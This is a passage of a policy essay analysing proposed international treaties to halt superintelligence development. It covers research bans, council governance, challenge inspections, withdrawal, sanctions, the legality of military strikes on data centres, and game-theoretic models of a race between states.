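Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for their research ban. Under the act's "born secret" doctrine, all information about the design of atomic weapons, even what a private citizen worked out alone, was secret by default until officials released it. The draft's Research Controls division would have a similar job to the US officials who decide what nuclear information people may publish.

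The doctrine shows that a democracy can restrict a whole category of knowledge for decades, but it fits AI badly. In 1946 the American government controlled most of the knowledge it wanted to protect, because its own secret project had produced it. Companies and universities produced modern AI, and much of what they know is already public. The act also kept bomb research secret so that the government could continue it, whereas Article VIII would stop the research everywhere. Secrecy also failed to keep the bomb in American hands, since the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Later efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons relied heavily on controlling uranium and plutonium, and the AI treaty would have to rely on controlling chips in the same way.

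Scher and colleagues also cite American export rules on cryptography, which are a closer match because cryptography consists of mathematics and software. The United States treated it as a weapon until 1996. The precedent is discouraging because strong encryption spread around the world anyway.

The draft cites the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, as a precedent for supporting researchers who lose their work. Those scientists needed the money because the state that employed them had collapsed. Leading AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world, and some could live on their savings while they worked in secret. Offering money is still worth trying, since paying 10,000 researchers $500,000 a year each would cost $5 billion, which is small compared with the industry's spending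 on data centres. But money would not persuade someone who believes superintelligence would be good for humanity to stop working on it.

### Free inquiry and who draws the line

Article VIII would make it illegal to teach or publish some ideas. In American law a treaty cannot override the Constitution, and nobody knows whether even the nuclear secrecy rules would survive a full constitutional challenge. In 1979 a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether those rules are constitutional. In 1996 another federal judge held that computer source code counts as speech under the First Amendment.

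Scher and colleagues reply that the ban would be narrow, and suggest that governments could start by restricting the funding and publication of research. Restricting funding is safer, since a government can refuse to pay for research without censoring anyone. A government could also ban experiments run on AI chips, because experiments are easier to regulate than speech. These measures would avoid much of the constitutional problem, but people could still publish theoretical ideas that others might test elsewhere.

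Scher concedes that governments could misuse the verification methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The MIRI draft argues that racing to ASI threatens freedom more, because it could put the most powerful technology in history under the control of perhaps one to ten people. This is a serious reply for people who expect ASI soon, but those who doubt that ASI is near will see only a new power to watch scientists, and would need firm limits on that power before agreeing.

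The committee that classifies research would decide what counts as a "significant" improvement, and it could change the categories itself, subject to veto by the treaty's governing council. It would face pressure from companies to permit more research and from worried governments to permit less. Classifying research would also be hard. For example, the researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 were working mainly on machine translation, which a committee at the time might well have approved as a narrow application. A stricter rule could forbid any method that works equally well on unrelated tasks, but it would also forbid many improvements useful in medicine and science.

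Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible. Article VIII lets researchers ask for rulings and request changes, but it doesn't let them appeal to an independent body. Allowing such appeals and publishing the reasons for each decision would make abuse harder, though a committee still couldn't know what an idea will lead to.

The treaty could also hinder safety research. Some alignment work makes models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and helped turn language models into popular chatbots. A new method of that kind could be illegal under Article VIII, whose list of permitted fields does not mention safety. Drafters could fix this by naming safety research as controlled, letting it continue under supervision. That would not answer Amodei's argument that researchers learn more from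 stronger models, because the treaty would still prevent those models from being built.

Finally, a discovery can be short enough to fit on a few pages. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by saying full disclosure "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", ETV Bharat reported. AI companies already have reasons to keep their best methods secret, and a treaty could require better security. But Barnett rates continued progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, and one leak could spread a method everywhere. Inspectors could keep the leaked method off monitored clusters, but they could not stop people from using it on 16 chips. Drafters should therefore assume that some forbidden methods will leak when they set the limits for unmonitored chips.

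## Who decides, who inspects and when the halt ends

Limits on chips, training and research would need regular revision, and someone would have to act when a state broke them. Under the MIRI draft, two bodies would do this work. The Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check how people use them and propose new limits.

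### A council of two

The Council's members pay for the agreement and set its budget and policy. They appoint the Technical Body's Director-General and approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. Council decisions must be unanimous, and either member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. The Council can invite other countries to join its debates, but they cannot vote. It could admit more members later, although MIRI's *Summary* of the draft allows for a council that never has more than its first two members. Scher and colleagues want it small so that few governments have to agree before a rule can change.

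The Technical Body has seven divisions. One tracks the manufacture of chips and another tracks their use. The other five classify research, collect intelligence from member states, review new AI models, manage money and staff, and handle legal compliance. The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once. Either government could leave the post empty by refusing every candidate.

In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the maximum size of clusters exempt from monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The draft leaves open whether the Director-General could reissue a lapsed change.

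Scher and colleagues argue that unanimity protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But it lets either government block a stricter limit while better algorithms make the old one less effective. Drafters could fix this by making the limit fall automatically each year unless both governments agreed to keep it.

### Following one suspected breach

Article X contains a promise to protect informants' identities, but it also requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Suppose a technician reports that her employer is running 2,000 H100s in an unregistered warehouse. If she works on a secret Chinese government project, her report could go straight to Beijing. She may report anonymously, but that won't help much if only a few people know about the warehouse. The sharing clause needs an exception for informants' identities.

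Another member state then takes up the case:

1. It notifies the accused state, the Director-General and the Council. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaining state asks the Council for help. The Council can have the Technical Body gather documents or hold closed technical meetings.
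3. The Council decides whether to order a challenge inspection. If it does, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
4. The inspectors, whom both the accuser and the accused have approved, visit the site. They report to the Council only what bears on the agreement.
5. The Council decides whether there was a breach. It can demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions.

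Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, but chose five because AI moves quickly. Five days may still be too long. With the 24 hours' notice, the owner has six days, in which 2,000 H100s could complete about half of a training run at the Strict Threshold and 3,900 could finish one. The owner could also move the chips, since 2,000 of them fill 250 standard servers, which a few lorries could carry. Nobody searches the lorries until the Council has ordered an inspection. A state can avoid giving this warning by requesting an inspection at once under Article X, but the Council has no deadline for deciding on the request and can order at most 20 inspections a year in any one country unless it votes to raise the number.

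A bigger problem is that if the warehouse is in Ohio or Shenzhen, the government responsible for it can veto both the inspection and the finding. The Council cannot then be the neutral arbitrator that MIRI says it could be, because one of its two members is the suspect.

The arms-control treaties that Scher and colleagues cite are stricter on this point. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, let each side make up to 18 inspections a year without any council's approval. The book's draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, requires only a majority of its council, on which the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto. The United States and China might refuse to join on those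 terms, since other countries could outvote them over their own military sites.

Supporters of the MIRI draft could reply that the two powers would not depend on a formal finding. Each would verify compliance through its own intelligence agencies, using all the Technical Body's data, and Article XII lets a state act on credible evidence before the Council has ruled. These arrangements might help the two deter each other, but they would do much less for a third country. If Japan suspected the United States, it would see only the information that the Council chose to share, and it would have no vote. A simple fix would be to follow New START and give each Council member a yearly quota of inspections that the other could not refuse. Other treaty members could have a smaller quota.

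### Amending the agreement and leaving it

An amendment to the MIRI draft takes effect as soon as the United States and China agree on it. The other members receive the text with an explanation and may suggest changes, which the Council can ignore. All members can attend a review conference every three years, but the conference cannot change anything. Under international law, an amendment binds only the states that accept it unless the treaty provides otherwise. This draft does, so a country that joins could later be bound by changes it never accepted.

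By contrast, the book's draft lets any member propose an amendment, but a third of the members must support considering it, and a single objection defeats it. The single-objection rule protects small countries but could leave the text unchanged for decades. A majority of the council could still change the numerical limits.

Both drafts have no end date. A state may leave on much the same grounds as under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it must give 12 months' notice instead of three. During that time, it must send its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties.

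A state that left the treaty would keep its scientists, its copies of existing models and its clusters of 16 chips or fewer, even if it had complied until then. It could do research that is forbidden to members, and it might also have hidden some chips. Training a frontier model would still be difficult because members would refuse to sell it more chips, and they could still take Protective Actions against it.

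But a government that was leaving in order to build ASI would have little reason to hand over its chips. The agreement would have helped it by gathering many of them into known sites under its control. If it seized a million H100s and linked them, it could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if states had instead destroyed the chips and dismantled the supply chain. They allow the chips to remain because they expect good verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement to be enough.

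They also list ways to make leaving harder, none of which the draft requires:

- The United States and China could install killswitches in each other's clusters.
- New chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences.
- States could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

The first two need hardware controls that can resist a determined government, and those do not exist yet. A killswitch would also let each power damage the other's economy in an unrelated dispute. Data centres in third countries are feasible now, but both powers would have to trust the host.

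The MIRI draft also doesn't cover what happens when a Council member withdraws. That country would keep its veto during the 12 months, so it could reject every place the other member proposed for the departing country's chips. Once it left, the Council would consist of one country. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles was also meant to last indefinitely, but it broke down after the United States accused Russia of cheating and left in 2019.

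### Power over other countries and over citizens

The United States and China would have a large say in other countries' AI industries. In any member state, a training run above the Monitored Threshold would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Either inspector could refuse permission to an Indian company, for example. The inspectors would be barred from taking away data or storage devices, but they could remember a useful method from the code they had reviewed.

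Scher and colleagues reply that the arrangement reflects who already holds power over AI and centralises only what it must. The first point is realistic, and it may be enough to persuade other countries to join. But it does not explain why the Indian company needs permission from two foreign governments when the Technical Body could send its own inspectors.

Citizens have reason to worry too. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse centralised chips, monitored training runs and records of what researchers do. They reply that a race to ASI threatens freedom more, that governments already carry out extensive surveillance, and that international control, narrowly defined powers and transparency could limit the new kind. These safeguards are sensible, but the draft does more to protect states' secrets than citizens' rights. Only a state can start a dispute under Article XI,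 so a scientist whose own government misused the system would have nowhere to complain. An independent tribunal would help, but China, a one-party state with half the votes on the Council, might well refuse to accept one.

### A later agency or a single laboratory

Miotti's compute-cap draft would take effect without any agency to run it. States would report their own hardware and promise to negotiate in good faith to create one. The treaty would come into force 60 days after the second country ratified it, so two countries could be bound by a ban that nobody was checking. Members would take suspected breaches to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, and would settle disputes by negotiation. They could leave on six months' notice and keep their chips. This draft would be much easier to sign than the MIRI draft because it postpones the hardest decisions.

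*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving one multinational body the sole right to do advanced AI research. Member states would forbid everyone else to train models above a compute limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10^24 FLOP. All countries could join the ban and share the benefits, such as new medicines, but only carefully vetted experts could do the research. They would work in a guarded facility cut off from the internet, perhaps in Singapore, and could go to prison for leaking secrets.

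A method that makes AI safer by getting the same ability from a smaller model could also make the largest models much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want MAGIC to vet its results before sharing them, even with scientists from member countries. This vetting would make it hard for those countries to check what MAGIC was doing. The plan also has no voting rules, although whoever controlled MAGIC would control the only advanced AI in the world. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a single centre might make slower progress than many independent teams, so they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. A network would bring in more ideas but give thieves more places to steal from.

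### Ending the halt

Supporters say the halt should last until people can build superintelligence safely. To apply that standard, a treaty needs a test of safety and someone to judge the result.

| Proposal | Test for ending the halt | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | None in the articles; the commentary suggests conditions | United States and China |
| Book's draft | None | Every member, since one objection blocks an amendment |
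| Compute-cap draft | "Compelling evidence" that the agency can build and deploy ASI safely | The future agency |
| MAGIC | Proof that its present models are safe before it builds stronger ones | Not named |

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might wait to end the halt until alignment research has had years of success and there is an established consensus that its methods would work on ASI. They would also want strong controls on misuse, and say leaders may wish to deal with mass unemployment and concentrated power first. The Council would not have to meet any of these conditions. The United States and China could lift the halt by amendment even if most scientists and every other member objected. They could also largely lift it without an amendment by letting the Technical Body raise the training thresholds, since the draft does not define how large an increase would require one.

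The main difficulty, however the condition is worded, is that nobody can try an alignment method on ASI before ASI exists. Any consensus would have to rest on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. States could raise the limit in small steps, and before each step researchers could publish predictions of what the new models could do and where the safety methods might fail. If the predictions were wrong, the limit would stay where it was. Under MAGIC's similar plan, scientists would first build provably safe models that match existing ones, then expand them slowly and stop whenever the proof failed. Small steps would produce evidence, but the last step, to a system that could overpower its testers, would still depend on a prediction.

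The people who decide whether a system is safe should also be separate from those who build it. MAGIC would apparently assess its own work, and the compute-cap draft's agency would both research powerful AI and decide whether it could safely build such systems. Staff who had spent years on a system would have strong reasons to find it safe. A second body with full access to the research but no part in it could make the decision, though its members would need the same secret knowledge.

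A temporary ban could also become permanent. Under the MIRI draft, the halt continues unless both powers agree to end it, so either could prolong it for reasons unrelated to safety, for instance because it expected to lose the race that followed. Under the book's draft, any member could prolong it. According to the commentary on that draft, countries can agree to stop the race without agreeing on what comes afterwards, which they can negotiate separately. This makes the treaty easier to conclude, but it offers no protection if the later negotiations fail.

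An expiry date would give some protection against a halt that lasts too long. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for a term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. But an expiry date would also let either power end the halt by refusing to renew it, whether or not anyone had solved alignment. People who expect ASI to kill everyone would rather the halt last too long than end too soon. Those who put the risk at 5% and count only people now alive have reason to want an expiry date. The two sides might accept a halt with no expiry date if each three-yearly conference had to publish an independent scientific assessment of whether the halt was still necessary.

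Governments could also end the halt out of fear, before anyone had met a safety test. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building ASI themselves. Governments are less likely to abandon the agreement if inspections convince them that their rivals are complying, which is another reason to remove the veto over inspections.

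## Enforcing the halt

Inspectors can detect cheating but cannot stop it, so Article XII of the MIRI draft sets out how other governments may respond. They would normally begin with sanctions and diplomacy, and could escalate to Protective Actions such as sabotage, the seizure of chips or air strikes. These measures apply to both members and non-members.

### Sanctions

Article XII lists four measures that should normally come before force: trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It sets no minimum time for trying them.

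Non-members would face trade restrictions from the first day, even if they had no interest in superintelligence. Members would deny them AI chips by default and would need permission to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology. These include phone processors, so a non-member might struggle to make ordinary electronics. Its companies could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, though Scher and colleagues note that members could forbid this too.

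A chip embargo should work better than most sanctions because very few countries can make AI chips, whereas North Korea could produce its own plutonium. But an embargo wouldn't affect chips a country already has, and broader sanctions have a mixed record. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, about nine years after the first UN sanctions. North Korea has tested five more bombs since the Security Council imposed sanctions over its first test in 2006. Sanctions would also come too late to stop a state with thousands of hidden H100s from finishing a training run at the Strict Threshold. They would be most useful against slower efforts, such as building a chip factory.

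### When force is allowed

Any member could take Protective Actions, not only the United States and China. Article XII attaches these conditions:

| Condition | Weak point |
|---|---|
| "Credible evidence" that a state or group is working toward ASI, or is about to | The attacking state judges its own evidence |
| Force is necessary, proportionate and a last resort | Emergencies and "time-sensitive situations" are exempt from trying other means first |
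| The attacker limits harm to civilians and essential services | Only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements" |
| No annexation, regime change or other wider aim | Nobody checks this during the operation |
| A public statement gives the purpose, the targets and the conditions for stopping | It may come after the attack if security requires |
| The action ends once the threat has gone | The draft does not define who certifies this for the coalition |
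| The Executive Council reviews the action | The review comes afterwards, and the United States or China could veto a finding against itself |

The exemption for time-sensitive situations could cover almost any case, because a large cluster can finish a forbidden training run in days. Drafters could narrow it to runs that would finish before the Council could meet.

The standard of evidence is also low. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction it did not have, relying on intelligence their leaders had presented as solid. Scher and colleagues cite the UN inspections of Iraq in the 1990s and the bombing campaign of December 1998 as precedents, but leave out the invasion. Even the 1998 campaign is discouraging, because inspectors left just before the bombing and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

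The list of breaches that can justify force oddly omits Article X, which covers challenge inspections. Refusing to admit inspectors would therefore not by itself be grounds for Protective Actions, although other states would probably treat it as evidence of a more serious breach.

Under *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a majority of the fifteen-member Council could condemn an attack, even one by a great power. If the Council found an attack unjustified, it could impose only the penalties it has for any other breach. Those penalties suit a state that has broken the training limits, and the article does not provide for compensating the state attacked.

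Members would also promise not to retaliate against a "measured" Protective Action. Suppose India and Pakistan had both joined, and India bombed a Pakistani data centre. India would have been the first to judge whether the raid met the conditions, and if it did, Pakistan would have to accept it. A nuclear-armed government seems unlikely to keep that promise. A country that had never joined, or had withdrawn, would not be bound by the promise, and it would have no right to use the dispute procedure if the attack was a mistake.

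### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

The proposal to enforce a halt by air strike became widely known in March 2023 through Yudkowsky's TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted states to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, limit the computing power used in training, lower that limit over time, and track every chip sold. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, others should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that diplomats should say openly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

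A reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing, and it drew much hostile coverage. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that he was asking readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his policy might cause. The headline reflects his ranking of the two disasters, but a reader could easily take it to mean that he wanted a nuclear war. Other critics accused him of calling for nuclear strikes or of encouraging people to attack AI companies.

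Eliezer Yudkowsky said on Twitter that he was not proposing nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign a treaty. He confirmed that states should be willing to destroy a dangerous data centre even if it belonged to a nuclear power. In a later essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he says that a conventional missile would be enough and that critics invented the phrase "bombing datacenters" and attributed it to him. He also argues that attacks by individuals would achieve nothing, because other companies would buy the chips and other researchers would make the same discoveries. He thinks state force is different because governments can announce the rule in advance and anyone can avoid the penalty by obeying it.

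This responds well to the charge of inciting violence, but it does not answer a more careful objection. A commenter on a forum copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* said that attacking countries "whether or not they sign up" goes well beyond enforcing a treaty. Yudkowsky accepts that most agreements bind only their signatories and that attacking non-signatories would be extraordinary. A rule announced in advance can be predictable and still unlawful, and the country under attack would not have consented to it.

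### What international law allows

Sanctions are mostly lawful unless a trade agreement or other treaty forbids them. Force is much harder to justify. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another. The two main exceptions are self-defence and action authorised by the Security Council. Many lawyers also consider a cyberattack that physically destroys equipment a use of force.

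Article XII of the MIRI draft relies on the right of self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers extend it to an attack that is about to begin. The traditional standard, which comes from the British destruction of the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837, is that the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run doesn't fit this standard well, because the developer may intend no harm and the danger may be years away.

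Yudkowsky has cited Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. The Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the UN Charter. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thinks Israel was right to attack, but objects that an unlawful strike cannot serve as a legal precedent. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the strike backfired by pushing Iraq into a larger, secret nuclear weapons programme.

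Supporters of the draft could argue that the law should consider when the last chance to act will pass. Some lawyers already take this view of imminent attacks, and the argument would help if a government were preparing to use ASI as a weapon. It helps less with an accident, since self-defence presupposes an attacker. States can plead "necessity" when they face a grave danger but no attacker. The usual example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a stranded foreign oil tanker that Britain bombed in 1967 to burn off the oil. But bombing a country is far more serious than bombing a wreck, and necessity cannot excuse aggression against another state.

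A treaty cannot remove these limits for a state that never signed it. Article 103 of the Charter also gives UN members' duties under the Charter priority over their other agreements. Article XII of the draft refers to non-members acting "in violation of" its rules, but those rules do not bind states outside the treaty.

The case for force is stronger against members, because a state can consent to foreign action on its territory. The founding treaty of the African Union, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent still counts if the government objects when the troops arrive. A right that individual states can use on their own judgement is also open to abuse. In 1960 Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved a right to "take action" to protect the constitutional order of Cyprus. Turkey relied on that right when it invaded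 in 1974, and its troops are still there.

Acting through the Security Council is safer. Scher and colleagues cite its powers under Chapter VII of the Charter as a precedent for Protective Actions, but those powers belong to the Council, not to individual states. If the Council finds a threat to peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force against any country, whatever treaties that country has signed. It has also made rules for all states, such as Resolution 1540 of 2004, which requires them to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could extend the main prohibitions on ASI to countries outside the agreement.

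Such a resolution would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. The Council could act legally against most countries, but not against any of those five without that country's consent. Under the MIRI draft, an appeal to the Council is only one of the steps that may come before force, so a treaty member could attack even after the Council had refused. Drafters who want lawful enforcement would have to require the Council's approval and accept that it will sometimes refuse.

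### Threatening sabotage without a treaty

Some people think states could restrain one another without signing an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government that tried to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could begin by spying on it and secretly disrupting its training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack the power supply or, finally, the data centre.

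Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe this is already the situation, because large data centres are easy targets and the great powers are capable of sabotage. They want governments to make the threats clear and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. This approach would not require governments to trust one another or admit each other's inspectors.

The name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, but the comparison is weak. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas a government using sabotage has to act first, in peacetime, based on intelligence about a rival's research. It may act after the rival has already copied the finished model to other sites, or start a conflict over a harmless project by acting too early. A rival could also protect its work by burying its data centres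 or spreading the work among many sites. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, is among the critics who think the proposal needs clearer red lines.

Defenders can reply that sabotage can be useful without being certain to succeed. A company may hesitate to spend billions of dollars on a training run that a foreign agency could ruin, and a delay of some months may be useful. This seems right for large, visible projects. But the system is meant to prevent one state from dominating the others and does not prohibit superintelligence, so rivals who tolerated each other's gradual progress could still reach it together. The system also has a legal problem, because the Charter bans threatening unlawful force as well as using it.

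Each proposal could improve the other. The MIRI draft provides a measurable limit and a way for governments to learn whether a rival has crossed it. But it lists cyberattacks, seizures and military strikes in one paragraph without ranking them by severity. Ranking them explicitly, so that governments try the least destructive effective measure first, would make the draft's proportionality requirement easier to apply.

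### Could enforcement start a war?

The most serious objection to Article XII is that enforcing it could cause a catastrophe before anyone builds ASI. Governments have used force to stop nuclear programmes mainly in countries that did not yet have the bomb. Israel attacked Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor but negotiated instead, partly because North Korea could have shelled Seoul in response. Under an AI treaty, air strikes would probably also be a real possibility against weak states but close to unthinkable against China or the United States.

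Yudkowsky considers a case in which North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He would have diplomats warn North Korea that the site would be destroyed with conventional weapons unless it was shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since this would end badly for its leaders, but he would accept the risk.

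That is plausible if North Korea's leaders believe the attack will be limited to one building. They may fear it is the start of an attempt to overthrow them. Article XII is meant to reassure them: it rules out regime change and requires a public statement of aims. They might still remember Libya, which gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 and whose leader was overthrown in 2011 after a NATO air campaign.

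Yudkowsky also argues that plain threats prevent wars. He suggests that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he misread Britain's polite diplomatic language, and that Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake about Kuwait in 1990. But clear signals also failed in both cases. Britain signed a formal alliance with Poland a week before the invasion, and Iraq stayed in Kuwait past the Security Council's public deadline to leave in January 1991.

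A rough calculation shows how much depends on the target. Counting only people now alive, a strike saves more lives than it costs if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than

*w* × *D* / 8.2 billion,

where *w* is the chance that it leads to nuclear war and *D* is the number of people that war would kill. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. The 30 million deaths for a smaller war are only an illustration.

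| Chance that the strike leads to nuclear war | Deaths in that war | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 billion | 6.1 points |
| 1% | 5 billion | 0.6 points |
| 10% | 30 million | 0.04 points |

The case for a strike depends on how much that particular strike would reduce the risk from ASI. Someone who expects ASI to kill everyone could easily justify striking a huge project that was close to success. But companies have trained models with 500 times as much computing as the Strict Threshold without producing ASI, so a run slightly over the limit probably adds very little risk, at least with today's algorithms. Destroying the site might also only delay the project. The MIRI draft presumes that such a run is an attempt to build ASI, but a breach of that size would not justify even a small chance of a great-power war.

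One could argue that states must punish small breaches or the whole agreement will collapse. This is a good reason for sanctions or the loss of some chips, but a much weaker reason for bombing, because other states may not believe a government that threatens war over a small breach.

MIRI answers the general objection by arguing that states which understand the danger of ASI may attack one another even without an agreement. An agreement gives them other options to try first, including inspections, a dispute procedure and sanctions. Scher and colleagues add that openly stating the rules for using force strengthens deterrence and makes abuse harder.

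Governments do not seem frightened enough today to bomb each other's data centres, so the claim that they would act even without a treaty is doubtful for now. It is more convincing for a world in which a treaty is possible, because the United States and China would be unlikely to sign one unless they had become very afraid of ASI. Both would then be safer with inspectors in each other's data centres than relying only on spies and guesswork.

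But this is an argument for inspections and a dispute procedure, and it does not show that Article XII should authorise individual members to attack. The authorisation could make strikes more common by giving a state with other motives a respectable excuse. States could keep the rest of the agreement and leave force to the Security Council and the existing law of self-defence. The drafters would object that this would make the threat less clear, and that a reckless government might gamble that nobody would act.

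If the article stays, it needs a separate threshold for military action, much higher than the one for sanctions. Drafters could base this threshold on the size of the cluster and on evidence that the project could produce ASI before milder measures took effect. Members should have to show the accused government their evidence before an attack, except where the warning would let that government finish the training run or move the chips.

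## Why states would join or refuse

Supporters of a halt often say that any government would sign once it understood the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites North Korea as evidence. The country's leaders defied international law to get nuclear weapons but have never used them, because they do not want to die.

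The page concedes that a reckless state might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but argues that the true odds are far worse. "Understanding the danger" therefore means accepting that ASI would almost certainly be fatal, and many AI researchers do not. The median answer in the 2023 survey of researchers was 5%, the same as the risk in the reckless gamble. The claim may well hold for governments that share Yudkowsky's view, but a treaty also needs support from governments that do not share it.

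### A race between two states

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much a state's choice depends on the odds of extinction. Two equally matched states each choose to halt or to race. If both halt, each gets 0. Winning the race is worth *V*, extinction is worth −*L*, and losing to a rival whose ASI turns out safe is worth 0. Building ASI causes extinction with probability *p*.

If the other state halts, racing is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*. Halting is better when *p* is greater than *V* / (*V* + *L*), which is 10% if *V* is 10 and *L* is 90.

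If the other state races, halting is worth −*pL* and racing is worth (1 − *p*)*V*/2 − *pL*. The risk of extinction is the same either way, so racing is better unless extinction is certain. This assumes that a second racer adds no risk. At a risk of 20%, a state's payoffs are:

| | Other state halts | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | −18 |
| Race | −10 | −14 |

Both states do best by halting together, but either will race if it expects the other to. Shared fear therefore makes agreement possible but does not guarantee it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes the real race in similar terms, as a problem of trust.

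The more dangerous a state thinks frontier AI is, the less it needs to trust its rival to halt. If it puts the risk at 20%, it should halt unless it thinks its rival is more than 71% likely to race. At a risk of 12%, that threshold falls to 31%. A second racer may also add risk, since companies in a close race have reason to cut corners. If a second racer would raise the 20% risk by more than about four percentage points, halting is better whatever the rival does.

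Extinction is arguably much more than nine times as bad as winning is good. If *L* is 990, the threshold falls from 10% to 1%. It also falls if winning is worth less than leaders suppose. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre argues that people would turn against human-level AI if they saw it as "power-absorbing rather than power-granting", meaning it would take power from whoever built it. A leader who believed this would have little reason to race even if extinction were unlikely.

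Published models differ on whether fear can stop a race, largely because they assume different starting situations. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that a worse catastrophe does not deter racing, because both sides suffer it whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out of the decision. That matches the right-hand column of the table. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will keep accelerating, whereas a treaty aims to stop both sides at once. He contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research institute RAND, in which states choose before the race begins. In their model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

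Tan suggests making the winner share its gains. If the winner in the illustration gave half its prize to the loser, a state whose rival had halted would do better to halt too once the risk passed 5.3%, rather than 10%. A state would also gain nothing by joining a race its rival had started. But it is hard to see who could make a state that controlled ASI keep such a promise.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Its model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. By its formulas, if two evenly matched states are fairly sure ASI is possible and the winner takes everything, each will pause alongside the other once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. For a state to pause while its rival keeps racing, the ratio has to be about 8.9.

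These figures are too optimistic for a halt. In the model, one of the two pausing states still wins later, and safely, so a pause sacrifices much less than giving up ASI indefinitely. In the simpler illustration, where a state that halts gives up the prize, a 15% risk requires a ratio of 5.7 even if the rival halts too. Roussel and colleagues also identify a case that arises only when one state is ahead, in which the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard races to overtake it.

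### Inspections instead of agreement about the risk

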